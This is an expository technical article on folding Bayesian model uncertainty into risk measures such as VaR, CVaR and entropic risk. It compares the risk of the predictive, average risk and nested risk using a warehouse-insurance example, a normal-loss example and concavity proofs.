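# Combining outcome risk with uncertainty about the model: risk of the predictive, average risk and nested risk

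## Three ways to combine a risk measure with uncertainty about the model

A risk measure is a rule that turns the probability distribution of a loss into a single number. Banks use these numbers to set capital, and insurers use them to set reserves. The textbook theory takes the distribution as given, but people judging a real risk usually have several candidate distributions, with some evidence for each, and must decide how the number should reflect their uncertainty about which is right. Three approaches are common. The first blends the candidates into a single distribution and measures its risk. The second measures the risk under each candidate and averages the results. The third also measures the risk under each candidate, but then applies a second risk measure to the distribution of results. On the same evidence, the largest of the three answers can exceed the smallest by 75% or more.

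### One decision, two models

Suppose an insurer must decide whether to cover a warehouse full of batteries for a year. It will pay out nothing, 10 million if one bay burns, or 40 million if the whole building does. The loss $X$ is the payout. Throughout, losses are positive numbers, and larger is worse.

A model is a candidate probability distribution for the loss, written $P_\theta$, where $\theta$ labels the candidate. The insurer considers two models. Under the mild model, fires rarely spread and the three payouts have probabilities 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. Under the harsh model, fires spread easily and the probabilities are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. After reviewing claims on similar buildings, the insurer gives the mild model a probability of 0.75 and the harsh model 0.25. These updated probabilities form the posterior, written $\pi$. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each model's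 earlier probability by the probability of the data under that model, then rescaling the products to sum to one. One more claim-free year on a similar building would multiply the odds on the mild model by 0.80/0.50, raising its probability from 75% to about 83%.

Weighting the models by the posterior gives a single distribution, the predictive, also known as the mixture:

$$\bar P = \int P_\theta \, \pi(d\theta),$$

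which for two models is just a weighted sum. The predictive probability of losing the whole building is $0.75 \times 0.04 + 0.25 \times 0.20 = 0.08$.

That 8% combines two kinds of uncertainty. Outcome risk, or aleatoric uncertainty, is what remains when the model is known. An insurer who was certain of the mild model still could not tell whether this warehouse will burn this year. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is doubt about which model is right. In *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control*, Ma, Chen and Xu (2024) distinguish the two by the effect of more information, which can in principle reduce model uncertainty, while even the most accurate model of a random process gives only probabilities.

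### Turning a distribution into a number

The simplest risk measure is the mean, which is 3.2 million under the mild model. A steady small loss and a rare ruinous one can have the same mean, so most risk measures put their weight on the upper tail.

Value-at-risk, or VaR, at level $\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the loss:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X) = \inf\{x : P(X \le x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

Under the mild model, the payout is at most 0 with probability 0.80 and at most 10 million with probability 0.96, so VaR at 0.9 is 10 million. The loss exceeds VaR at 0.9 at most 10% of the time, and the size of the excess doesn't affect VaR. If the building were worth 400 million instead of 40 million, the mild model's VaR at 0.9 would still be 10 million.

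Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, repairs this. (Other names for it are expected shortfall and average value-at-risk.) CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the mean of the worst $1-\alpha$ fraction of losses, or equivalently the average of the VaRs above $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_s(X)\,ds.$$

Under the mild model, the worst tenth of outcomes consists of 4 percentage points at 40 million and 6 percentage points at 10 million, so CVaR at 0.9 is $(0.04 \times 40 + 0.06 \times 10)/0.1 = 22$ million. The common description of CVaR as the mean of the losses at or above VaR holds for distributions without lumps of probability, as Qian, Wang and Wen (2015) point out in *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty*, but here it would wrongly give 16 million.

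The same paper takes from Rockafellar and Uryasev a second formula for CVaR, as a minimum over a threshold $t$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{t}\left\{ t + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,E\big[(X-t)^+\big]\right\},$$

where $(X-t)^+$ is the part of the loss above $t$, and zero when the loss stays below it. One can read $t$ as money set aside in advance, with any expected overshoot counted ten times over when $\alpha = 0.9$. Under the mild model, setting aside nothing costs 32 million on this reckoning, setting aside 10 million costs $10 + 10 \times 0.04 \times 30 = 22$, setting aside 20 million costs 28, and setting aside 40 million costs 40. The minimum is the 22 from before, and the threshold that attains it is the VaR. For a fixed $t$ the expression in braces is linear in the distribution, and this does most of the work in proofs about mixtures.

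Entropic risk weights losses exponentially:

$$\rho_\gamma(X) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log E\big[e^{\gamma X}\big].$$

The parameter $\gamma > 0$ sets the aversion to risk. With losses in millions, the mild model has an entropic risk of 3.6, close to the mean, at $\gamma = 0.01$ and 12.3 at $\gamma = 0.1$. As $\gamma$ grows, the entropic risk approaches 40, the largest possible loss.

Here are the two models and their predictive side by side, in millions:

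| | Mild model | Harsh model | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| Probability of 10 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.195 |
| Probability of 40 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Mean | 3.2 | 11 | 5.15 |
| VaR at 0.9 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| CVaR at 0.9 | 22 | 40 | 34 |
| Entropic risk, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 12.3 | 25.0 | 17.3 |

A coherent risk measure meets four conditions from Artzner and co-authors (1999). It is monotone, so a position that loses at least as much as another in every state of the world has at least as high a risk. It shifts with constants, so adding a sure loss of 5 million raises the risk by 5 million. It scales with the losses, so doubling every loss doubles the risk. Finally, the risk of the pooled position $X+Y$ is at most the risk of $X$ plus the risk of $Y$.

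CVaR is coherent, but VaR is not, because it fails the pooling condition. If two independent loans each have a 6% chance of losing 100, each has a VaR at 0.9 of zero. The chance that at least one defaults is about 11.6%, so the pair has a VaR at 0.9 of 100, which is more than the sum of the separate VaRs. CVaR at 0.9 is 60 for each loan and 103.6 for the pair, which is less than the sum. Entropic risk fails on scaling, because doubling every payout under the mild model raises it from 12.3 to 48.0, where coherence would require 24.6. It still satisfies a weaker property, convexity, which means that the risk of holding part of one position and part of another is never higher than the corresponding weighted average of the two risks. Hamel (2018), in *Monetary Measures of Risk*, classes it as convex but not coherent.

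Papers differ in whether they measure gains or losses and in how they define the level, which can cause mistakes. Hamel works with gains and defines the level as the size of the tail, so his average value-at-risk of a gain at level 0.1 is the CVaR at 0.9 of the corresponding loss. Ma and colleagues work with losses but also define the level as the size of the tail, so their VaR at 0.01 is the VaR at 0.99 in this report.

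### Mixing two distributions is not pooling two positions

The coherence conditions concern positions that someone might hold together. A mixture is different from a combined position, but the two are easy to confuse because both involve a weighted sum.

Suppose position $X$ always loses 0 and position $Y$ always loses 100. An investor who holds half of each always loses 50. An investor who faces an equal mixture of the two distributions loses either 0 or 100, each with probability 1/2. CVaR at 0.9 is 50 for the first investor and 100 for the second. Pooling the positions lets a good result on one offset a bad result on the other. In a mixture only one of the distributions applies, so no offsetting is possible, and the investor faces the extra uncertainty of not knowing which one it is.

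Bignozzi, Macci and Petrella (2017), in *Large deviations for risk measures in finite mixture models*, write the two operations as $pX + (1-p)Y$ for random variables and $p\mu + (1-p)\nu$ for their distributions. The sum of random variables is diversification, so a risk measure ought to be convex in it. The mixture has "a higher risk profile", in their words, and they conclude that a risk measure should not be convex there. The property that fits mixtures points the other way. A risk measure is concave in the distribution when the risk of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the risks of its components:

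$$\rho(\bar P) \;\ge\; \int \rho(P_\theta)\,\pi(d\theta).$$

The same risk measure can be convex in the position and concave in the distribution. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2023) note in *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* that CVaR has both properties, and that VaR is neither convex nor concave in either the position or the distribution.

### The three combinations

**Risk of the predictive.** Blend first, then measure once:

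$$R_{\text{pred}} = \rho(\bar P).$$

For the warehouse, with CVaR at 0.9 as the risk measure, the risk of the predictive is 34 million. The models and their weights affect it only through the mixture. An insurer that knew for certain that payouts of 0, 10 and 40 million had probabilities 0.725, 0.195 and 0.08 would also get 34 million. Any two states of knowledge with the same predictive get the same risk, regardless of how much of the uncertainty is about the outcome and how much is about the model.

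The approach comes from actuarial work of the 1990s. In *Subjective risk measures* (1999), Siu and Yang used Bayesian statistics to define a "subjective risk measure" and found closed forms for it in special cases. Where the assumptions about the model and the prior were too strong, they approximated it using credibility theory, the actuarial method of blending an individual's record with that of a larger group.

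**Average risk.** Compute the risk as if each model in turn were true, which gives the per-model risk $\rho(P_\theta)$, and take the posterior mean:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \int \rho(P_\theta)\,\pi(d\theta).$$

The warehouse has per-model CVaRs of 22 and 40 million, and their average is $0.75 \times 22 + 0.25 \times 40 = 26.5$ million. This average doesn't reflect how much the per-model risks differ. It would be the same if both models had a CVaR of exactly 26.5 million, although the insurer would then have no doubt about how large the risk was. Fadina and colleagues credit the average expected shortfall to Wang and Ziegel in 2021, and Ma and colleagues credit the average of a wider family, the spectral risk measures, to Li and co-authors.

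**Nested risk.** The per-model risk depends on $\theta$, and the posterior makes $\theta$ random, so the per-model risk is itself a random variable with a distribution of its own. Nested risk applies a second risk measure to that distribution:

$$R_{\text{nest}} = \rho_{\text{out}}\big(\rho_{\text{in}}(P_\theta)\big), \qquad \theta \sim \pi.$$

For the warehouse, the inner CVaR is 22 million with probability 0.75 and 40 million with probability 0.25. If the outer measure is also CVaR at 0.9, it averages the worst tenth of this distribution. The harsh model has probability 0.25, so it accounts for all of that tenth, and the nested risk is 40 million. The outer measure can depend on the spread and tail of the per-model risk as well as its mean. Average risk is the special case in which the outer measure is the expectation.

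An insurer with 30 million to back the policy would therefore write it if it used the average risk of 26.5 million, but refuse it if it used either of the other figures, even though the probabilities are the same in all three cases.

The nested form comes from Qian, Wang and Wen (2019; manuscript January 2015), who called it composite risk and introduced the words "inner" and "outer" for its two layers. They wanted a single framework for optimisation under uncertainty, and observed that risk measures had until then been applied only to the loss itself, not to uncertainty about its distribution. The nested form also preserves convexity. If the loss is convex in the decision, and both the inner and the outer measure are convex, then minimising the nested risk over a convex set of decisions is a convex problem, which standard methods can solve. Ma and colleagues extended the idea to sequential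 decisions, where the posterior changes after every step, under the name Bayesian composite risk. In reinforcement learning, *SENTINEL* (2021) uses "additive" for the average and "composite" for the nested form.

The three also differ in how much computation they need when no closed formula exists. Shevchenko (2008), in *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty*, describes how a bank can simulate the 0.999 quantile of its annual loss from fraud, system failures and similar events. Each round draws new parameters from the posterior and uses them to simulate one year's loss, by drawing a random number of events and a random size for each, then adding up the sizes. After many rounds (Shevchenko advises at least 100,000), the simulated losses are a sample from the predictive, and their 0.999 quantile is the risk of the predictive. Average and nested risk need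 the 0.999 quantile for every draw of the parameters, so each draw needs its own full simulation. With 1,000 posterior draws and 100,000 simulated years for each, that makes 100 million simulated years instead of 100,000.

Shevchenko also describes an alternative in which the bank computes the posterior distribution of the quantile, forms an interval that contains the true quantile with probability $q$, and holds capital equal to the interval's upper end. With a one-sided interval, this is nested risk with VaR in both layers, at 0.999 inside and $q$ outside, though he does not use the term. He prefers the predictive quantile. Besides the computing time, he objects that someone has to choose $q$ and that it is hard to justify the customary 0.95 for a 0.999 quantile. Any nested measure has this difficulty, since the data do not determine the outer level.

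### Where the three agree, and where the worst case fits

If every risk measure involved is the expectation, the three combinations coincide. Qian and colleagues prove it by exchanging the order of integration:

$$\int \left(\int x\,P_\theta(dx)\right)\pi(d\theta) \;=\; \int x \left(\int P_\theta(dx)\,\pi(d\theta)\right) \;=\; \int x\,\bar P(dx).$$

The left side is the average of the per-model means, which is also the nested risk with expectations in both layers. The right side is the mean of the predictive. For the warehouse both sides are 5.15 million, whether computed as $0.75 \times 3.2 + 0.25 \times 11$ or read from the mixture's column in the table. They are equal because the mean is linear in the distribution. Someone who cares only about expected loss can therefore use the mixture without choosing among the three. Any difference among the three comes from curvature in one of the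 risk measures.

This requires an expectation in both layers. Qian and colleagues also study an inner expectation with an outer VaR, which gives an upper confidence bound on the expected loss. If the outer measure is CVaR at 0.9 instead, the result for the warehouse is 11 million, the harsh model's mean, compared with a predictive mean of 5.15 million.

The most cautious option is the worst case over models, which is the largest per-model risk among the models that the posterior does not rule out. Nested risk equals this worst case when the outer measure is as severe as possible. In the warehouse example, the inner measure stays at CVaR with level 0.9 while the level $\beta$ of an outer CVaR increases. At $\beta = 0$ the outer measure is the plain mean, and the nested risk is 26.5 million. At $\beta = 0.5$ the outer measure averages over the worse half of the posterior, made up of the harsh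 model's probability of a quarter and an equal share from the mild model, and the nested risk is 31 million. From $\beta = 0.75$ upwards the nested risk is 40 million, the worst case. It reaches the worst case before $\beta = 1$ because there are only two models, whereas with a continuum of models it does so only as $\beta$ tends to 1.

Every coherent risk measure is the largest expected loss over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR at level $\beta$, the set contains every reweighting that multiplies no probability by more than $1/(1-\beta)$. The nested risk with an outer CVaR is therefore the largest average risk that any such reweighting of the posterior can produce. At $\beta = 0.5$ no model's weight may more than double, so the harsh model's weight goes from 0.25 to 0.5 and the average becomes $0.5 \times 22 + 0.5 \times 40 = 31$. At $\beta = 0.9$ weights may grow tenfold,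 so all of the probability can go to the harsh model. An outer CVaR thus expresses limited distrust of the posterior, and taking the worst case over models removes the limit.

Several established methods are worst cases of this type. Distributionally robust optimisation, which guards against the least favourable distribution in a set, uses an expectation as the inner measure and the worst case as the outer one. Worst-case VaR and worst-case CVaR change only the inner measure. All these methods ignore the models' weights, so a model with a posterior probability of 0.001 counts as much as one with a probability of 0.9. A related property of the worst case is uncertainty aversion, which means that adding a model to the list never lowers the assessed risk. Averages generally lack this property, but Fadina and colleagues, who describe it, do not regard that as a defect, since a new model under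 which the position looks safe may be a good reason to lower the assessment.

Cuchiero, Gazzani and Klein (2022), in *Risk measures under model uncertainty*, give conditions under which the worst case, a supremum of risk measures over a set of models, equals a risk measure under a single probability. They focus on the mixture as that probability, with the prior representing something like a regulator's beliefs, and interpret the result as a Bayesian approach to worst-case risk. Without those conditions the two can differ, as they do for the warehouse, where CVaR at 0.9 is 40 million in the worst case and 34 million under the mixture.

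### A normal loss with an unknown mean

With only two models, the arithmetic is easy but the general pattern is hard to see. A normal distribution shows it better because every quantity has a closed form.

Suppose the loss is normal with unknown mean $\theta$ and known standard deviation 4, and the posterior for $\theta$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The 4 measures outcome risk and the 3 measures model uncertainty. Observing one more loss would reduce the 3 to 2.4, since reciprocal variances add ($1/9 + 1/16 = 1/2.4^2$), but would not change the 4. The risk measure is VaR at 0.99, and the 0.99 quantile of a standard normal variable is $z = 2.326$.

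Start with the per-model risk. If $\theta$ is the true mean, the 0.99 quantile lies 2.326 standard deviations above it:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{0.99}(P_\theta) = \theta + 4z = \theta + 9.31.$$

The average risk is the posterior mean of this expression, which is 9.31 because $\theta$ has mean 0. It does not depend on the posterior's standard deviation, so an insurer whose posterior for the mean had a standard deviation of 30 would also get 9.31.

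To compute the risk of the predictive, we write the loss as its unknown mean plus independent noise. Both parts are normal, so the predictive is normal with mean 0 and variance $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$. Its standard deviation is 5, and its 0.99 quantile is $5z = 11.63$.

To compute the nested risk, we treat the per-model risk $\theta + 9.31$ as a random variable, which is normal with mean 9.31 and standard deviation 3. With VaR at 0.99 as the outer measure, the nested risk is $9.31 + 3z = 9.31 + 6.98$, or 16.28 when the terms are added before rounding.

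| Combination | General formula | Standard deviations 4 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | $\sigma z$ | 9.31 |
| Risk of the predictive | $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}\; z$ | 11.63 |
| Nested risk, VaR at 0.99 in both layers | $(\sigma + \tau)\, z$ | 16.28 |

In the table, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome around its mean and $\tau$ is that of the posterior for the mean. The standard deviation of the predictive is the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs 3 and 4. Independent errors normally combine this way, because a high mean and a bad draw around it seldom occur together. The nested risk instead adds the two legs. It is the 99th percentile of the outcome when the mean is itself at the 99th percentile of its posterior, 6.98. The gap between the predictive's 11.63 and the nested risk's 16.28 comes entirely from measuring the two uncertainties one after the other instead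 of together.

CVaR behaves the same way here. The closed form that Qian and colleagues quote for normal losses replaces the multiplier 2.326 with 2.665 at level 0.99, so the three figures become 10.66, 13.33 and 18.66. The ascending order is particular to such cases. For the warehouse, VaR at level 0.9 has an average risk of 17.5 million, which is higher than its risk of the predictive, 10 million.

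The example also shows a weakness of the worst case over models, which is infinite here because a normal posterior gives some probability to arbitrarily large means. With an unbounded posterior, one has to use a less extreme measure than the worst case, or restrict the set of models and justify the restriction.

### Two look-alikes

Plugging in a single best model is the most common substitute for all three. The analyst estimates the parameters, treats the estimate as the truth and reports $\rho(P_{\hat\theta})$. Shevchenko describes this as common practice for bank capital, where analysts typically ignore the uncertainty of the estimate. In his simulation, it means using the same fixed estimate every time instead of drawing from the posterior. Bignozzi and colleagues list a version of it, choosing the model with the highest posterior weight, as an approach separate from model averaging and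 from the worst case. For the warehouse, the most probable model is the mild one, so the plug-in CVaR is 22 million and ignores the harsh model's 25% probability.

In the normal example, the best estimate of the mean is 0, and the plug-in VaR at that mean is 9.31, the same as the average risk. The two agree because the per-model VaR moves one for one with $\theta$, so averaging the VaRs gives the VaR at the average mean. They generally differ when the per-model risk is nonlinear in $\theta$. For an exponential loss with rate $\theta$, for example, the VaR at 0.9 is $2.303/\theta$. If the rate is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the per-model VaRs are 4.61 and 1.54, and the average risk is 3.07. The plug-in VaR, at the mean rate of 1, is 2.30.

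The other look-alike averages over the tail level. *Financial Risk Under Shortfall Level Uncertainty* (Asadi, Racine and colleagues, 2025) defines Bayes expected shortfall as the expected value of CVaR under a prior on the level at which it is computed. Its name and formula are easy to confuse with average risk, but it uses only one loss distribution, and the prior describes how prudent the user wishes to be. Under the mild model, CVaR is 22 million at level 0.9 and 6.4 million at level 0.5, so a user who gave each level a weight of one half would report 14.2 million. This calculation doesn't use the harsh model. Risk measures that weight different parts of a single distribution's tail are well established (they include the spectral measures above), but none of them accounts for model uncertainty.

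Ma and colleagues show, however, that an average of VaRs over models can sometimes be rewritten as an average of VaRs over levels under the true model. Their example is the exponential loss. Suppose the true rate is 1. The VaR at 0.9 computed with a rate of 0.5 is 4.61, which is also the true model's VaR at 0.99. The VaR at 0.9 computed with a rate of 1.5 is 1.54, which is the true model's VaR at about 0.785. Averaging over the two candidate rates therefore gives the same 3.07 as averaging the true model's quantiles at 0.785 and 0.99. But these levels depend on the unknown true rate, and their weights come from the posterior. Another year of claims would change those weights even if the insurer's appetite for risk stayed the same.

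## Why the risk of the predictive is usually at least the average risk

For the warehouse, with CVaR at 0.9, blending the models first gave 34 million and averaging the per-model risks gave 26.5 million. To see why blending gives the larger number, we can treat the insurer's uncertainty as one pool of scenarios, each made up of a model and a payout. The CVaR of the predictive is the mean payout over the worst tenth of the pool. The average risk is also a mean over a tenth of the pool, but that tenth consists of the worst 10% of the mild model's scenarios and the worst 10% of the harsh model's. No tenth of the pool can have a higher mean than the worst tenth, so the average risk cannot exceed the risk of the predictive.

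Tselishchev works out how the worst part of a mixture divides among its components in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall* (2019). By his formula, the tail for the warehouse consists of the worst 5.6% of the mild model's scenarios, with a mean payout of 31.3 million, and the worst 23.1% of the harsh model's, with a mean of 36.0 million. The harsh model has a quarter of the posterior probability but supplies 58% of the tail. Weighting the two means by their shares of the tail gives the 34 million.

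### The proof for CVaR

Tselishchev's proof uses this division of the tail. After finishing it, he found that Pertaia and Uryasev had already published a shorter proof, based on the formula for CVaR as a minimum over thresholds. Their proof also gives the exact size of the gap.

Write $c_\theta(t)$ for the cost in the threshold formula when model $\theta$ is true, which is $t$ plus the expected overshoot divided by $1-\alpha$. Its smallest value over all $t$ is the model's CVaR. Now fix one threshold $t$ and use it for every model. Expectations are linear in the distribution, so the cost of $t$ under the predictive is

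$$\bar c(t) = \int c_\theta(t)\,\pi(d\theta).$$

No threshold can cost less under a model than that model's own best threshold, so $c_\theta(t) \ge \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(P_\theta)$ for every $\theta$. Averaging over the posterior gives

$$\bar c(t) \;\ge\; \int \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(P_\theta)\,\pi(d\theta).$$

The right side does not depend on $t$, so the inequality holds at the threshold that minimizes the left side. At that threshold the left side equals $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\bar P)$, which completes the proof. The proof requires only that expected losses are finite. CVaR is concave in the distribution because it is the minimum, over thresholds, of functions that are linear in the distribution.

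The warehouse costs, in millions, show the argument at work:

| Threshold | Mild model | Harsh model | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 110 | 51.5 |
| 10 | **22** | 70 | **34** |
| 40 | 40 | **40** | 40 |

Bold marks the lowest cost in each column. Costs are linear between these thresholds, so no other threshold does better. Every entry in the last column is the 75:25 average of the other two in its row. The average risk uses the lowest cost from each model's column, even though these lie in different rows, while the risk of the predictive must use both models' costs from the same row.

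### What the gap measures

The best single row is the one for 10 million. That threshold is ideal under the mild model, but under the harsh model it costs 70 million when 40 was attainable. The excess of 30 million has a probability of one quarter, which makes 7.5 million on average, exactly the difference between 34 and 26.5. In general, if $t^*$ is the best threshold under the predictive,

$$R_{\text{pred}} - R_{\text{avg}} = \int \Big[c_\theta(t^*) - \min_t c_\theta(t)\Big]\,\pi(d\theta).$$

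The bracket is how much is lost by setting the threshold without knowing that $\theta$ was true. The gap for CVaR is therefore the expected value of learning the true model before setting the threshold. Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information, which is the most that someone should pay to learn a fact before acting on it. The outcome risk remains whether or not the true model is known.

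The identity is exact, but an insurer should pay 7.5 million for the information only if each million of shortfall costs it ten million. The calculation also leaves out other uses of the information, such as refusing the policy after learning that the harsh model is true.

A gap of zero means that one threshold is best for all the models, which happens when they share an $\alpha$-quantile, but the models can still disagree. Suppose the insurer is sure about how fires spread but not about the value of the building, which is equally likely to be 40 or 400 million. Both models have the mild model's probabilities, so both have a VaR at 0.9 of 10 million. Their CVaRs are 22 and 166 million, with an average of 94 million. The worst tenth of the mixture consists of 2 percentage points at 400 million, 2 at 40 million and 6 at 10 million, so its mean is also 94 million. The insurer is very uncertain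 about its risk, but the gap is zero because learning the building's value would not change the threshold.

When the best threshold does vary across models, small differences in it add very little to the gap, because the objective whose minimum over thresholds is the CVaR is almost flat near that minimum. In the earlier normal example, with a standard deviation of 4 for the outcome and 3 for the unknown mean, the gap for CVaR at 0.99 is $2.665 \times (5-4)$, or about 2.7. If the posterior standard deviation of the mean were ten times smaller, at 0.3, the gap would be about ninety times smaller, at about 0.03.

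### Other measures with the same order

Spectral measures are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels, with weights that the user chooses in advance. The inequality holds for CVaR at each level, so Tselishchev extends it to all spectral measures by averaging. The gap for a spectral measure is the same weighted average of the CVaR gaps. For a measure that gives half its weight to CVaR at 0.5 and half to CVaR at 0.9, the warehouse has a risk of the predictive of 22.15 million and an average risk of 18.4 million. At 0.5 both risks are 10.3 million, because 0 is a median of both models, so the whole difference comes from the 0.9 level.

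Entropic risk needs a different argument. The expectation $E[e^{\gamma X}]$ is linear in the distribution, and the logarithm is concave, so Jensen's inequality gives

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log \int E_\theta\big[e^{\gamma X}\big]\,\pi(d\theta) \;\ge\; \int \frac{1}{\gamma}\log E_\theta\big[e^{\gamma X}\big]\,\pi(d\theta).$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, the risk of the predictive in the warehouse example is 17.3 million and the average risk is 15.5 million. The logarithm is strictly concave, so the two are equal only if every model has the same entropic risk. A shared quantile, which made them equal for CVaR, would not be enough here.

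For the mean plus $\delta$ times the variance, the law of total variance gives the gap directly. The variance of a mixture is the average variance of the models plus the variance of their means. The mean itself is the same on both sides, so

$$R_{\text{pred}} - R_{\text{avg}} = \delta\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi\big(E_\theta[X]\big).$$

The warehouse models have means of 3.2 million and 11 million. The variance of those means is 11.4, which is the difference between the predictive's variance of 121.0 and the average variance of 109.6. When models have the same mean, the predictive's variance equals the average variance, even if the models disagree about everything else.

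Embrechts, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Bayes risk, elicitability, and the Expected Shortfall*, bring CVaR, entropic risk and mean plus variance under one definition. A Bayes risk measure is the lowest expected penalty attainable by choosing a single number before the loss occurs:

$$\rho(P) = \min_t E_P\big[L(t, X)\big].$$

They also require the best choice of $t$ to shift with the loss, so adding 5 million to every outcome raises the best $t$ by 5 million. The word "Bayes" comes from statistical decision theory and does not imply a posterior over models. The proof for CVaR and the value-of-information reading both apply unchanged to every Bayes risk measure. Only the chosen number differs, being the VaR for CVaR, the mean for mean plus variance and, with a suitable penalty, the entropic risk itself for entropic risk. Most Bayes risk measures are not coherent. Embrechts and colleagues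 prove that the only coherent ones are CVaR, the mean and weighted averages of the two. A general spectral measure is not a Bayes risk measure, because it needs a separate threshold for each level, but it is still concave.

### How far the result extends

Acciaio and Svindland (2013), in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?*, ask which convex risk measures have this property. Their main positive result concerns comonotone measures. Two losses are comonotone if they always rise and fall together, so neither can offset the other. A risk measure is comonotone if the risk of two such losses combined equals the sum of their separate risks. CVaR and the spectral measures are comonotone.

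The proof compares two contracts. For the warehouse, both depend on a random rank between 0 and 1, which determines a payout under the mild model and a payout under the harsh model. The blended contract pays 75% of the mild payout plus 25% of the harsh payout. The lottery contract pays the full mild payout with probability 0.75 and the full harsh payout otherwise, depending on a spinner that is independent of the rank. At any given rank the two contracts have the same expected payout, but the lottery adds the spinner's noise. Adding noise of this kind never lowers a convex risk measure that satisfies a mild continuity condition, so the lottery is at least as risky as the blend.

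Both payouts in the blend rise with the rank, so they are comonotone, and the risk of the blend is the weighted average of the per-model risks. The lottery has the same distribution as the predictive. Computing CVaR at 0.9 directly confirms both statements. The blend pays 17.5 million between ranks 0.90 and 0.96 and 40 million above 0.96, so its mean over the worst tenth is 26.5 million. The lottery's CVaR is 34 million.

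Acciaio and Svindland also show that the reverse order does not hold in general. Suppose a convex risk measure, with the risk of a zero loss set at zero, never gave the predictive more than the average risk, whatever the models. The mild model is a mixture of three sure losses of 0, 10 and 40 million, so its risk would be at most $0.80 \times 0 + 0.16 \times 10 + 0.04 \times 40 = 3.2$ million, which is its mean. But the mild model is also a sure loss of 3.2 million with noise added, so its risk must be at least 3.2 million and therefore equals the mean. The same argument works for any loss with finitely many values, and continuity extends it to the rest. The expectation is therefore the only convex risk measure with this normalization that is also convex in the distribution.

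### Coherent measures that break the order

The convex measures that are not comonotone fall between these two results. Some of them, like entropic risk, are still concave in the distribution, but others are not, even among the coherent ones. Under standard technical conditions, every coherent risk measure that depends only on the distribution is the largest value over some set of spectral measures. Each spectral measure is concave in the distribution, but the maximum of concave functions need not be. Acciaio and Svindland construct a coherent measure that is not concave by taking two ways of weighting the tail, neither of which is uniformly more severe than the other, and using whichever gives the higher risk.

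For example, a regulator computes two risk measures for each loss, CVaR at 0.5 and the average of the mean and CVaR at 0.9, and requires capital equal to the larger. Both measures are coherent, and so is their maximum. One model of the loss is the mild model from the warehouse example, and the other gives an even chance of losing 10 million or nothing.

| | CVaR at 0.5 | Half mean, half CVaR at 0.9 | Required capital |
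|---|---|---|---|
| Mild model | 6.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Even chance of losing 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Equal mixture | 8.2 | 10.05 | 10.05 |

The average of the required capitals is 11.3 million, but the mixture needs only 10.05 million. In this example, both of the figures used to set the capital are linear along the mixture, because the two models share a median and a 0.9-quantile. Averaging the per-model capitals charges each model on whichever figure is worse for it, while the mixture has to be charged on a single one of the two figures.

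Expectiles are measures of this kind, and researchers became interested in them because they allow direct comparison of competing forecasts, which CVaR on its own does not. The expectile at level $\tau$ is the number $x$ at which the expected amount by which the loss exceeds $x$, weighted by $\tau$, equals the expected amount by which it falls below $x$, weighted by $1-\tau$. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) states that expectiles are coherent for $\tau$ of at least 1/2. Embrechts and colleagues show that they are not concave in the distribution, except at $\tau = 1/2$, where the expectile is the mean. They remark that this is surprisingly hard to verify directly, but two simple losses are enough to show it for a single level. At $\tau = 0.9$, a loss of 100 with probability 0.5 has an expectile of 90, and a loss of 200 with probability 0.1 has an expectile of 100. The average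 of the two expectiles is 95, but the equal mixture of the two distributions has an expectile of about 92.6.

For every coherent measure, the risk of the predictive is at least the average risk when one of two models gives a constant loss. Acciaio and Svindland prove this for a constant loss of zero, and it extends to any constant loss because adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the risk. Someone who is unsure whether a hazard exists, but has only one model of it if it does, can therefore rely on the inequality without checking whether the measure is comonotone.

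### The same gap in machine learning

Researchers who study the reliability of classifiers subtract an average from a predictive in much the same way, usually with entropy in place of a risk measure. The entropy of a distribution $p$ is $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, which is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. As Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) describe in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, the standard approach divides the entropy of the predictive into two parts:

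$$H(\bar P) = \int H(P_\theta)\,\pi(d\theta) + I(X;\theta).$$

The average entropy represents outcome uncertainty. The remainder, $I(X;\theta)$, is the mutual information between the outcome and the model, which is how much we expect observing the outcome to reveal about which model is true. It is never negative. For the warehouse, with natural logarithms, the predictive's entropy is 0.754, the average entropy is 0.708 and the mutual information is 0.046.

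Entropy, like CVaR, is the minimum of an expected value. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability for every outcome and is penalized by minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. The expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster announces the true distribution, and it then equals that distribution's entropy. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) covers the class of penalties for which only the true distribution is the best forecast. For each of them, the lowest expected penalty is concave in the distribution, so the risk of the predictive is at least the average risk. The gap between the two is the average distance from each model to the predictive, measured by a Bregman divergence that depends on the penalty.

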